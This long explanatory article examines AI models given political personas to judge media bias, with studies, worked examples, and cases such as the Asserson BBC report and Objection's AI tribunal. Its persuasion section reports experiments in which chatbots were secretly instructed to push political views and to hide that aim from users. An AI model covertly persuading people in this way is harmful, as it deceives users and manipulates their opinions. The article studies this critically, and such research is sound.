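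The gaps between the parties also moved closer to the human ones but did not match them. Mistral Small's gap in ratings of Democrats rose from 0.05 to 1.02, about five-eighths of the human gap. Qwen2 72B's exaggerated figure of 4.45 fell to 2.72, still more than twice the human figure. The length and consistency of the interviews both seemed to matter. On the third survey, longer interviews brought the answers closer to people's, and rejecting inconsistent interviews reduced the distance from people's answers by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans.

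Republican personas generally fitted worse than Democratic ones, much as conservative personas did in Münker's experiment. An operator who checks only the progressive critic could therefore overestimate how well the conservative one works.

A media critic would need many such characters, because even a long biography of Tom Hale describes only one conservative. The operator could have several hundred of them judge each article, then report the spread of their judgements. But the three surveys asked about political parties, so the method would need to be tested separately on news.

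### Reacting to arguments as partisans do

People who take sides also react differently to arguments and evidence, as the hostile media effect shows. When people process information to reach a conclusion they want, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. In one experiment on support for an American energy law, people moved closer to their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion of the law.

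*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment and three others with ten models and no personas. The original studies had 8,558 participants. If the models had reacted to the different instructions as people did, their average answers would have risen and fallen with people's from one condition to the next. The correlations between the models' and people's averages ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and none was strong.

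Many answers were also missing. Only three models gave enough answers to compare on all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't give enough on any. The missing answers often depended on the topic or the wording, so dropping them could distort a simulated poll. An operator should report how many articles a critic declined to judge for each persona.

Pate and colleagues repeated the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes after giving some models a representative mix of demographic traits, which might have given them partisan motives. The models still didn't reproduce the human pattern. However, Pate and colleagues cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues (2025) that found human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas. The results may differ because of the traits, the models or the tasks, so a persona's reactions need testing on the kind of text it will judge.

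The models' opinions were also less closely tied to their assessments of the arguments than people's were. In two of the studies, participants rated a policy and the arguments for and against it. The correlation between the policy ratings and the argument ratings was 0.79 and 0.90 for people, but between 0.19 and 0.77 for the models. A model critic that lists strong objections to an article may therefore not have based its verdict on them.

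### A test on real readers

An operator can run a small version of these comparisons. The conservative critic and a sample of conservatives answer the same question about the same articles, choosing from the same possible answers. The no-persona baseline does this too, because the persona doesn't improve the prediction unless it predicts conservatives' answers better than the baseline does. The table below gives fictional figures for the share of verdicts that each article was biased to the left.

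| Article | Conservative readers | Conservative persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border arrests | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| Rent cap | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| School budget | 35% | 80% | 30% |
| Storm damage | 10% | 45% | 10% |

The persona ranks the four articles exactly as the readers do, so its rank correlation with them is 1. But it greatly overstates how many conservatives would complain, and its average error is 32.5 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the baseline. Either would do for an operator who needs only the ranking, but the persona is too inaccurate to support a published claim such as "90 per cent of conservatives would call this biased".

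The operator should also check how well one half of the readers predicts the other. If the two halves differ by 5 points on average, no persona can be expected to do much better. The operator should include two versions of a few articles, to test whether a change that affects the persona also affects people. The comparison needs repeating from time to time, as the Spanish barometers showed.

### Being right about the text

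A persona can also make a model worse at questions with a correct answer. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as law, mathematics and ethics. On ethics, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 27 per cent lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. It sometimes refused to answer, in one case on the grounds that a Trump supporter wouldn't know much about transition metals.

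Refusals made up less than 11 per cent of the errors for political personas, so most errors were harder to spot. Even on college mathematics questions that ChatGPT-3.5 answered under both personas, the Trump supporter scored 39 per cent lower. Telling the model not to refuse or not to rely on stereotypes hardly helped. Making the persona an expert in the subject worked better, but this requires knowing the subject in advance. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but 42 per cent of its personas did worse on at least one set of questions.

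These models are now old, and later results are mixed. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), accuracy on a hard science test differed little between personas of different genders and races. The largest gap between gender personas for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.2 per cent. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested personality types on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The effects on reasoning tests were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to random noise at 14 billion.

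However, *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found larger losses when models had to plan and act over several steps. Irrelevant demographic personas lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game by up to 26.2 per cent. A critic that judges one supplied article is probably at less risk than one that searches for background and checks facts before giving a verdict. This is an inference, because none of the three newer studies tested political personas or news.

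An operator can test whether a persona makes the model misread articles by asking it factual questions about them, with and without the persona. For the rent item, the questions could cover the result of the vote, who is quoted directly and whether the owners' objection appears. If the model gets 4 per cent wrong without a persona and 9 per cent wrong as a conservative, the persona is making it read less accurately. Some of the questions should have answers that weaken the persona's case. A conservative critic might notice that the owners are not quoted directly, but miss the sentence that reports their objection.

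## How the choice of instruction can produce a finding of bias

An operator can publish a finding of media bias that the texts don't support, without inventing data or making errors in the sums, by picking the instruction, persona or cut-off that gives the wanted result. This needn't be deliberate. Someone who is sure that a newspaper is unfair to landlords may assume a prompt is faulty if it produces no verdicts of hostility, and adjust it until it does.

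### Routes to a wanted result

A question can presuppose that an article is biased. If the operator asks "How does this article favour the tenants?", the model can reply that the fictional rent item gives one tenant a name, a job and a direct quotation. If the operator asks "How does this article favour the owners?", it can reply that the owners get the last word. Both replies are true, so an operator can collect accurate evidence for either conclusion by asking only one of the questions. A list of possible answers can also presuppose bias. If the model must choose between "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" biased, it can't call any article fair.

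Using only one political persona hides how much the judgements depend on that persona. If a conservative critic flags 80 of a newspaper's 100 articles as left-wing and a progressive critic flags 80 of the same 100 as right-wing, reporting only the first result would make the newspaper look left-wing.

The threshold for calling an article biased can even change the direction of the result. Suppose a model rates 100 articles from −5 (strongly biased to the left) to 5 (strongly biased to the right), with these fictional results:

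| Rating | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1 | 9 | 40 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

If every rating other than 0 counts as bias, 50 articles are biased to the left and 20 to the right. If only ratings at least two steps from 0 count, the totals are 10 and 12, and the newspaper seems to lean slightly right. Either threshold is easy to defend, since the low one catches subtle slant and the high one ignores trivial cases. But an operator who chooses between them after seeing the totals can choose which way the newspaper seems to lean.

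Trying several prompts and reporting only one can also produce a false finding of bias. Suppose a newspaper has no slant, and each prompt has a 5 per cent chance of finding one anyway. With 14 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 51 per cent. Prompts tested on the same articles aren't independent, so the real figure would differ. Rewording can also shift a model's verdicts systematically, so an operator who keeps trying prompts can get a false finding through the wording as well as by chance.

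Finally, the operator can present the result as neutral because a machine produced it. A model has no personal stake in rents or property prices, but it may have a default political lean, and it follows an instruction from someone who may want a particular answer.

### A simulated audit of a forum

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, models judged hateful Reddit posts under political personas, and their detection rates show how much one of these choices can matter. The table applies the published rates for Llama 3.1 70B to a hypothetical forum with 1,000 hateful posts against left-wingers and 1,000 against right-wingers. An accurate audit would report equal amounts of hate against the two groups.

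| Persona | Flagged posts against left-wingers | Flagged posts against right-wingers | What the audit would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 414 | 759 | 1.83 times as much hate against the right |
| Left-wing | 612 | 631 | Almost equal amounts |

An operator who used only the right-wing persona could announce that the forum is much more hostile to the right. The left-wing persona comes close to the correct answer here, but that doesn't make it neutral. If the forum instead has 1,000 hateful posts against liberals and 1,000 against Republicans, both personas give a tilted result:

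| Persona | Flagged posts against liberals | Flagged posts against Republicans | What the audit would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 510 | 680 | 1.33 times as much hate against Republicans |
| Left-wing | 696 | 555 | 1.25 times as much hate against liberals |

A persona can also reverse a real difference. Suppose 1,200 posts attack left-wingers and 800 attack right-wingers, so the left receives 1.5 times as much hate. The right-wing persona would flag about 497 of the posts attacking the left and 607 of those attacking the right, so the audit would show 1.22 times as much hate against the right as against the left.

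The published rates cover three text models, two kinds of persona, four left-wing target groups and three right-wing ones. An operator who picks one model, one kind of persona and one group from each side can therefore run 72 different audits (3 × 2 × 4 × 3). If each group receives the same number of hateful posts, 41 audits show more hate against the left, 30 show more against the right and one is a tie. The results range from 1.30 times as much hate against the left to 1.83 times as much against the right. The 1.83 result, the most extreme of the 72, appears in the first table.

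The persona largely determines which side an audit finds more hate against. Left-wing personas find more hate against the left in 33 of their 36 audits, and right-wing personas find more against the right in 27 of theirs.

These audits don't count false alarms, which would also affect the totals on a real forum. The posts about each group also differ, and attacks on right-wingers may have been more blatant, which could make any single persona's rates uneven between groups. That doesn't explain why the two personas disagree, because they judged the same posts.

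### The Asserson report on the BBC

Real disputes about AI and media bias often involve no political persona. In September 2024, the British-Israeli lawyer Trevor Asserson published a report alleging that the BBC had broken its editorial guidelines 1,500 times in its coverage of the Israel-Hamas war during the four months from 7 October 2023. PPC Land's *Report finds significant bias in BBC's coverage of Israel-Hamas War* lists 1,529 English web articles, 579 Arabic articles and 287 television broadcasts among the material. Six lawyers classified the material, and OpenAI's GPT-4 analysed it for comparison.

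The team described its use of GPT-4 in an interview transcribed in Coconote's *Assessment of BBC Impartiality Methods*. The researchers gave the model one article at a time and asked it two yes-or-no questions, roughly whether the text creates sympathy for Israel and whether it creates sympathy for Gaza. They divided the number of articles judged sympathetic to Gaza by the number judged sympathetic to Israel. They repeated the process with headlines alone and with translations of BBC Arabic's output.

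| BBC output | Items with sympathy for Gaza, for every one with sympathy for Israel |
|---|---|
| English articles | 1.5 |
| English headlines | 3 |
| Arabic articles | 3 |
| Arabic headlines | 6 |

The researchers set no correct ratio, so they don't claim that 1.5 alone is evidence of bias. They argue that headlines should match the articles beneath them, and that the BBC's Arabic service should match its English one. They also had GPT-4 label more than 600,000 items from nearly 1,500 outlets. BBC English was near the middle, leaning towards the Palestinian side, while BBC Arabic was close to Al Jazeera.

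The design avoids some obvious faults. The two questions mirror each other, and the model didn't receive the outlet's name. The team also repeated runs, and replaced "Israel" and "Gaza" with "Oz" and "Narnia" to check that the model was responding to the language rather than the places. The lawyers' classifications were close to the model's, and Asserson says the lawyers and data scientists kept their results separate until near the end.

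The choice of nouns still mattered. Asking about the Israeli and Palestinian people gave similar results to asking about Israel and Gaza, but when the researchers asked about the Israeli army and Hamas, the army received more sympathy. They reasonably took this as a sign that the model could distinguish civilians from fighters. But the same method can therefore give opposite answers about which side the BBC favours, depending on who represents each side. The team disclosed this in the interview, which counts against any suggestion that it hid the result.

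### A neutral reader, or an instruction without a persona?

The researchers do not mention a political persona in their account of the prompts. But Freedman (2024) writes in *BBC, bias and Gaza* that Asserson's report called ChatGPT an "unbiased proxy" for a casual news audience with no opinion on the conflict. That makes GPT-4 a simulated reader, so its judgements need to be compared with those of real readers even when it has no persona.

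The agreement with the lawyers is useful evidence that the labels weren't arbitrary, but it can't replace such a comparison. The Jewish Chronicle's *BBC’s reporting ‘at whim of individual journalists’* (2024) reports that all the lawyers and data scientists had personal ties to Israel. Their labels could still be right, but in the hostile media experiment, people's sympathies changed how they judged the same coverage of Israel, so these lawyers may not judge coverage as a casual audience would.

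The team also argued that the model's mistakes would average out over many items. Random mistakes would, but one of the researchers' own examples is a mistake the model could repeat whenever a phrase appears. It might read "Hamas hostages" as Hamas members held by Israel, and so find sympathy for Hamas. The researchers reply that a biased model would treat every outlet's headlines the same way. That helps when comparing outlets, provided they use such phrases about equally often.

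Part of the difference between headlines and articles may come from the arithmetic. The model found sympathy for both sides in 16 per cent of the articles but in less than 1 per cent of the headlines. The ratio seems to count an item with sympathy for both sides once for each side, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Take a fictional set of 100 articles:

- 26 create sympathy only for Gaza, 12 only for Israel, 16 for both and 46 for neither.
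- The ratio for the articles is (26 + 16) / (12 + 16) = 1.5.
- If the 16 mixed articles have neutral headlines and every other headline matches its article, the ratio for the headlines is 26 / 12 = 2.2.

In this example, the ratio rises by almost half without any headline favouring the wrong side. The actual mix of articles determines how much of the BBC's rise from 1.5 to 3 has this cause.

Freedman, a co-founder of the Media Reform Coalition, objects to using sympathy as a standard. He argues that for nearly the whole period the main story was Israel's bombardment of Gaza, so accurate reporting would create more sympathy for Palestinians. Oren Tsur, one of the data scientists, partly concedes the point in Ben-Gurion University's *Drs. Oren Tsur and Michael Fire part of team that analyzed BBC*, saying that the facts shape the reporting, but he maintains that the differences also show a problem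 with framing. Freedman's objection is weaker against the comparison between headlines and articles, which describe the same events, than against the comparison between English and Arabic, where the two services may have covered different stories.

### The BBC's objections and Asserson's defence

In its first statement, printed by The Jewish Chronicle, the BBC questioned the report's heavy reliance on AI and rejected counting words "divorced from context". It also argued that its duty is "due impartiality", not a balance of sympathy. The objection to word counts applies to some of the report's other findings. For example, The Jewish Chronicle reports that the team found Israel associated with "genocide" 283 times and Hamas 19 times. A count like this can't distinguish an article that endorses an accusation from one that reports a denial, unless whoever counts also checks the context.

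After studying the report, the BBC concluded that the report's method did not produce reliable results. Deadline's *BBC says AI study accusing it of pattern of bias against Israel* quotes the BBC as calling the use of AI to measure impartiality "unreliable and unproven".

Asserson replied that the team had asked GPT-4 to label sympathy, not to detect bias. He also said that the BBC had answered only about seven of the report's 27 areas of complaint, and that the one published paper it cited against the AI work had tested the older GPT-3.5. A colleague compared the BBC's objection to asking what centimetres have to do with height. The comparison assumes that sympathy measures impartiality, which is what the BBC disputes.

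In The Jewish Chronicle's *My forensic report exposes the scale of BBC bias against Israel* (2024), Asserson adds that the BBC can't know whether its coverage balances out over time, because it has no system for monitoring this. If he is right, the BBC's assurance of balance is also unproven, but that doesn't make his measurement valid.

The case shows that a model without a political persona can label thousands of texts consistently, but that the result still depends on the question it is asked. It doesn't show that Asserson's team manufactured its finding. It also doesn't establish that the BBC was biased, because GPT-4 didn't judge whether sympathy amounted to partiality.

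### The Centre for Media Monitoring's opposite conclusion

In June 2025 the Centre for Media Monitoring, part of the Muslim Council of Britain, concluded that the BBC was systematically biased against Palestinians. Middle East Eye's *BBC coverage of Israel's war on Gaza 'systematically biased against Palestinians'* reports that the centre analysed 3,873 articles and 32,092 broadcast segments from the first year of the war, and used AI to process the transcripts and label the speakers. According to the centre's summary, which the pro-Palestinian campaign group BRICUP reproduces in *Meticulous analysis of BBC’s systemic bias on Israeli/Palestine*, the analysis combined classification by a language model, keyword searches and case studies. Neither account mentions a political persona.

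The centre's most striking figure is that the average Israeli death received 33 times as much coverage as the average Palestinian death. In the period studied, 42,010 Palestinians and 1,246 Israelis were killed, about 34 Palestinians for every Israeli, so the two sides' deaths received about the same amount of coverage in total.

"The BBC covered both sides' deaths about equally" and "The BBC gave each Israeli death 33 times as much coverage" are both accurate and describe nearly the same count, but they suggest different verdicts. Someone who thinks coverage should be proportional to deaths will prefer the rate, while someone who thinks coverage never rises in step with a death toll will want to see how the BBC covers other wars. The centre did compare the BBC's Gaza coverage with 7,748 articles on Ukraine, though it compared how fully the BBC reported the facts of each war, according to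 Middle East Eye.

The count also depends on what qualifies as coverage. BBC articles about the war often include a standard sentence saying that Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. If that sentence counts as coverage of Israeli deaths, an article that is otherwise about a strike on Gaza adds to both totals. The effect could be large, because at least 40 per cent of the BBC's online coverage referred to the October attacks.

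The two reports disagree less about the content of the broadcasts than their conclusions suggest. On several subjects they simply measured different things.

| Subject | Asserson's team | Centre for Media Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 92% of Palestinian interviewees were civilians, against 63% of Israelis | The BBC interviewed 2,350 Israelis and 1,085 Palestinians |
| Words about victims | Terms referring to age were four times as common for Palestinians | "Massacre" was 18 times as common for Israelis |
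| Period | First four months of the war | First year of the war |

The BBC could have interviewed more Israelis but chosen Palestinian interviewees who were more sympathetic. It could also have mentioned children more often when reporting Palestinian deaths and used "massacre" more often for Israeli ones. A researcher who counts "child" as an emotive word but not "massacre" may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who does the opposite, even if a model counts the words perfectly for both.

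The academic study *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) found that the BBC, CNN and The New York Times gave more space and emotional detail to Israelis than to Palestinians. Over two days in January 2024, around an air strike that killed 22 Palestinians, the three outlets published 35 stories about Israelis and 6 about Palestinians. This supports the general direction of the centre's findings, but it doesn't directly test Asserson's ratios, because an outlet can publish many long stories about Israelis even if most of its headlines on the war create sympathy for Gaza.

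TRT World's *BBC’s Gaza coverage reveals staggering bias against Palestinians* presents the centre's use of a language model as an alternative to relying only on human interpretation, which can be subjective. Asserson's team made a similar argument for GPT-4. A model may well apply an instruction more uniformly than a group of people would, but people still decided to count deaths, interviews or sympathetic headlines, and these decisions strongly influenced what each report could find.

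The BBC answered the centre much as it had answered Asserson, questioning the apparent reliance on AI and denying that counting words can measure due impartiality. Complaints from both sides don't show that the BBC's coverage was fair.

Opposite findings don't prove that either report was manufactured. Honest researchers can get different results from the same coverage because they measure it differently, and one measure can be better than another. Evidence of manufacture would have to come from how the researchers worked, for instance if they discarded prompts that gave unwelcome answers or changed a definition after seeing the totals.

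### The Los Angeles Times and its counter-views

The Los Angeles Times attached AI judgements to its own journalism, whereas in the BBC disputes outsiders used AI to judge a news organisation. In March 2025 the newspaper launched Insights, a feature for opinion columns and other pieces with a personal viewpoint. An AI system labelled each piece's position between left and right, summarised its argument and listed different views on the subject. The newsroom didn't write or edit this text.

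One of the first pieces to receive Insights was a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim, California, where voters had removed Klan members from the city council a century earlier. Among the different views, the AI text included a statement that some local histories described the 1920s Klan as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change rather than as an explicitly hate-driven movement. It added that this description played down the Klan's threat. Critics read the passage as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed Insights from the column.

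Arellano, however, said the AI was right, because people in Orange County had long played down the local Klan. The AI's sentence fairly described how some people had told the story. But it appeared in a list of alternatives to a column critical of the Klan, where readers could take it for an argument in the Klan's favour.

The newspaper described no political persona, and the episode can be explained without one. A feature that has to offer different views on every column makes sense only if every column has another side worth presenting. If the model can't find a good counter-argument, it may supply a weak one or, as here, something that isn't really a counter-argument. The same could happen to a media critic instructed to list what every article leaves out.

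One column can't show whether the left–right labels were accurate or favoured either side. The labels also implied less than the "bias meter" that the newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had announced in December 2024. The newspaper later distinguished Insights from the meter, which it had not launched. A columnist is supposed to have a viewpoint, so the label "left" needn't imply a fault, whereas a bias meter on news reports would imply one, so it would need much stronger evidence.

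### Objection's paid verdicts

Objection, which launched in April 2026, sold judgements on whether statements in the media were true. Its founder was Aron D'Souza, who had worked with the billionaire Peter Thiel on the lawsuit that brought down the news site Gawker. Thiel was also one of Objection's backers. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* describes how the "private AI tribunal" was supposed to work:

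1. A customer paid between $2,500 and $5,000 to challenge a statement.
2. Investigators identified the factual claims and gathered evidence. The company said they included award-winning journalists and former CIA and FBI agents.
3. The journalist had an opportunity to reply.
4. A proprietary AI system judged the claims.

The company also promised an "Honor Index" that would rate how credible each journalist was.

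The system ranked evidence by how close it was to the event. Documents, court filings, emails and transaction records came first, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" came last. D'Souza called anonymous sources one of the great imbalances of power in the modern world, and argued that science doesn't rely on them. The Intercept replied that the whistleblower is usually the weaker party, since a whistleblower has more to fear from a large company than the company has from the whistleblower.

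The ranking has a sensible basis, because readers can check a court filing more easily than an unnamed person's account. But it could determine the verdict before the AI system sees the details of a case. Suppose two articles accurately report that a landlord overcharges tenants. One relies on leaked accounts and the other on three tenants who fear eviction if they give their names. Under the ranking, the second article's evidence counts as weaker simply because its sources need protection. Several models might agree on that verdict, but their agreement would be little evidence for it if they had all received the same ranking.

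If customers have to pay to challenge an article, a credibility rating based only on challenges would reflect who could afford to object as well as how often the reporter made mistakes. Suppose a reporter has written 200 articles, and customers pay to challenge two, both of which turn out to be wrong. All the challenged articles have failed, but they make up 1 per cent of the reporter's work.

One of Objection's own cases shows how selection can go wrong. The British newspaper The Mirror reported that Amazon staff had to keep working around a dead colleague, and credited the outlet it took the story from, The Western Edge. Objection investigated The Mirror's reporter, and its listed evidence included other outlets' versions of the story but not the original article. D'Souza answered that repeating someone else's defamatory claim is no defence in law. That is a fair point about liability,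 but it doesn't explain why the original was missing from the evidence.

The investigator in that case was also anonymous. D'Souza said that anonymity protected investigators from bribery and that the company would publish the name when the case ended. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that anonymity can be justified.

D'Souza defended AI judges as a way to reduce human bias, citing a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars. In their test, a model followed precedent 99 per cent of the time, and human judges 61 per cent. The scholars rejected the conclusion that the model was the better judge. They observed that it decided cases as law students did, while experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome. Their result is evidence that a model can apply a rule consistently, but not that Objection had chosen the right rule.

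The Intercept doesn't describe a political persona in the system. The cases it names were still under investigation, so they can't show whether the tribunal reached false verdicts or favoured one side. But they show that the choice of claims and the ranking of evidence could bias the results without any political instruction.

Objection took its site down in late May 2026, soon after D'Souza spoke to The Intercept. A notice said the company was rebuilding the site in response to feedback. D'Souza said the site closed because customers wanted more complex investigations and were willing to pay more for them.

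## Publishing the verdict: opposing panels, disclosure and effects on readers

A published verdict can change how people judge an article even when the verdict is wrong. The closest evidence comes from *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), which tested how a model's labels of political slant affect people's own. In August 2024, 124 people in the US each read the headlines and opening lines of three reports on one story. The reports came from outlets that AllSides rates left, centre and right, and participants were not shown the outlets' names. They labelled each report left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, either one sentence or three short points, and labelled the report again.

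After people saw GPT-4o's answer, their agreement with it rose from 61 to 72 per cent, but their labels matched the outlet ratings no more often than before. The number of matches stayed at 173 out of 372, because 19 labels changed to match the ratings and 19 stopped matching. People's matches rose from 68 to 76 per cent when GPT-4o's label matched the rating, and fell from 26 to 18 per cent when it didn't. Their confidence rose by just under half a point in both cases.

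People changed more labels after reading the longer, three-point explanation (37 of 186) than after reading the single sentence (14 of 186). GPT-4o wrote the two versions in separate runs and labelled 8 of the 60 reports differently between them, but the difference in changes remained when the researchers excluded those eight. The size of that difference is uncertain because only 51 labels changed in total. No one reviewed their labels without the model's help, so some of the extra confidence may have come from rereading.

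GPT-4o had no political persona here, and the task was to label extracts of about 77 words. Still, an operator should expect a critic's fluent case against the rent item to persuade some readers, whether or not it is sound.

### What biased chatbots do to opinions

An older experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), did use hidden political instructions. In it, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to GPT-3.5, which had been given a liberal instruction, a conservative one or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education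 by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Participants who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. The researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, though, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

A much larger and longer experiment suggests that covert influence is weaker in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

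The two groups also differed in how much argument they encountered, because the open conversation was about the policy from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. The results therefore don't show that persuasion works better when it is open. The effect of a single conversation can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026.

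In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade them. A media critic could therefore influence its readers even if its operator only asked it to judge.

None of these experiments tests a media critic directly. A chatbot responds to each user individually, whereas a published verdict is the same for every reader. The chatbot experiments also measured opinions about policy, while a verdict of bias is more likely to affect trust in an article or a newspaper. To test this directly, researchers could show people the rent item with no verdict, with a conservative critic's verdict, or with the same verdict and the critic's instruction. They would then ask participants how fair the item was and how much they trusted the newspaper, and repeat the questions some weeks later.

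### Why averaging two opposed critics can fail

An operator who doesn't want to publish one persona's opinion can run a panel of opposed personas, but the average of their ratings can be as misleading as either persona's rating. In this fictional example, a model under each of three instructions and people using a codebook rate four articles from −5 (biased to the left) to 5 (biased to the right).

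| Article | People with a codebook | No persona | Conservative persona | Progressive persona | Average of the two personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap | 0 | −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Landlord's opinion column | 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Border arrests | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

On the rent item, the two personas move the model's rating three steps in opposite directions from its rating without a persona. Averaging the two ratings cancels these shifts but leaves the model's default lean, so a fair article still looks left-wing. The column shows the same error.

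One persona may exaggerate more than the other, which also skews their average. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, the extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models further than the left-wing one did. A reader who sees only the average can't tell how much of it came from the stronger caricature.

The average also hides how far the critics disagree. The weather report and the border story both score 0, although the critics agree on the first and are eight steps apart on the second. *Ideology as a Problem* (Xia, Tang and Li, 2026) cites a similar problem in training, where a model built to satisfy people on average can miss what particular groups want.

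A panel is more useful when the operator publishes each camp's rating, the gap between the ratings, and the personas' objections, which an editor can check against the article. Each camp needs several personas, since even personas with the same politics often disagree on political material. The operator should also publish the model's rating without a persona to show how much each persona changed it, though that rating isn't a neutral midpoint, as the rent item shows.

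Agreement across the panel is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critics may all run on one model. If that model tends to overlook support for Democrats, as GPT-4o did in the study of television news, both the conservative and the progressive critic can overlook that support.

Adding models from other companies doesn't remove a lean they all share. Nearly all the models Sakhawat and colleagues tested placed articles to the left of the outlet's rating. If ten models each rate an article one step too far left, their average will also be one step too far left, and their close agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

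### Human reviewers from several camps

People can supply a standard from outside the models, as they do in the reviews and blind surveys that AllSides uses for its ratings. The company argues that a trustworthy rating can't depend only on "the biases of AI or insiders behind closed doors".

AllSides applied this argument to Insights, a Los Angeles Times feature that used AI to label the political leaning of opinion pieces. It examined 33 of these pieces and rated more than a third of them further left than the newspaper's system had. AllSides concluded that the system was biased to the left, because placing left-wing pieces closer to the centre made the newspaper look more balanced than it was.

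That count isn't enough to show a lean, because AllSides doesn't say how many pieces it rated further right than the system did. If that number was also about a third, the two sets of ratings differed without either leaning one way. AllSides sells bias ratings and advised the newspaper until February 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its more general point, that somebody other than the operator should check the labels, is still sound.

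Reviewers should label the article before they see the model's verdict, or they will probably move towards that verdict, as the participants in the study by Wang and colleagues did. If the reviewers split along political lines, the operator should report the split instead of taking a majority vote.

Asking the model to review its own verdict is much cheaper but seems to achieve little. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to reconsider its labels and be critical of its earlier analysis. Accuracy rose only from 49 to 51 per cent. The same model reached 62 per cent with a short prompt and no review.

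### Adjusting the output to match an annotator

Another remedy corrects the model's answer just before it comes out. A model that has to choose between "left", "centre" and "right" computes a raw score for each label, and the highest score wins. Xia and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and train a small correction to these scores on examples that people have labelled:

- New left score = L − s − g/2
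- New centre score = C + μg
- New right score = R + μs − g/2

L, C and R are the model's original scores. The correction calculates s and g for each text from the model's internal activity. A positive s moves the verdict from left to right, and a negative s does the reverse. g is never negative and moves support from both sides to the centre. μ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much the correction adds back.

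Suppose the raw scores for the rent item are 2.0 for left, 1.5 for centre and 0.5 for right, with s = 0.4, g = 0.6 and μ = 0.5:

- Left: 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.3
- Centre: 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8
- Right: 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4

The label changes from left to centre.

The researchers tested the method on MITweet, a collection of tweets labelled left, centre or right on 12 subjects. Before the correction, Qwen-2.5 7B labelled almost everything as left.

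| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 44.9% | 65.9% | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 66.8% | 37.4 | 50.8 |

These gains are large, but macro-F1 stayed low, and the correction was trained on a fifth of the labelled tweets while the uncorrected models were trained on none. BERTweet, an older and much smaller model fully trained on such labels, reached 62.5 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how this collection's labellers used the three words.

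Xia and colleagues present the method as a way to match particular annotators, but they tested it only on the collection's single set of labels, not on separate conservative and progressive labellers. If it works for individuals, it would suit a simulated reader. An operator could collect labels from real conservatives and fit the correction to them, which would define the persona more precisely than the word "conservative" does. The result would still be those conservatives' view of the article, and the correction would reproduce any bias in their labels.

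The method also requires access to the model's internal activity. Operators who rent a commercial model usually don't have that, so most media critics couldn't use it.

### What disclosure does

Labelling a verdict as AI-generated probably won't make readers more careful. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that worked for a campaign. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to do so. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice beside it varied.

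| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, the chatbot's purpose and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label, because at least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30 per cent later remembered seeing one. Learning the AI's purpose and instructions roughly halved the persuasion, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. People who read the instructions also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

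This result is compatible with that of Fisher and colleagues, who found that noticing the bias did not protect participants. Their study relied on what people happened to notice, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a random group specific information before the conversation began. An operator should therefore state the persona before the verdict rather than rely on readers to work it out.

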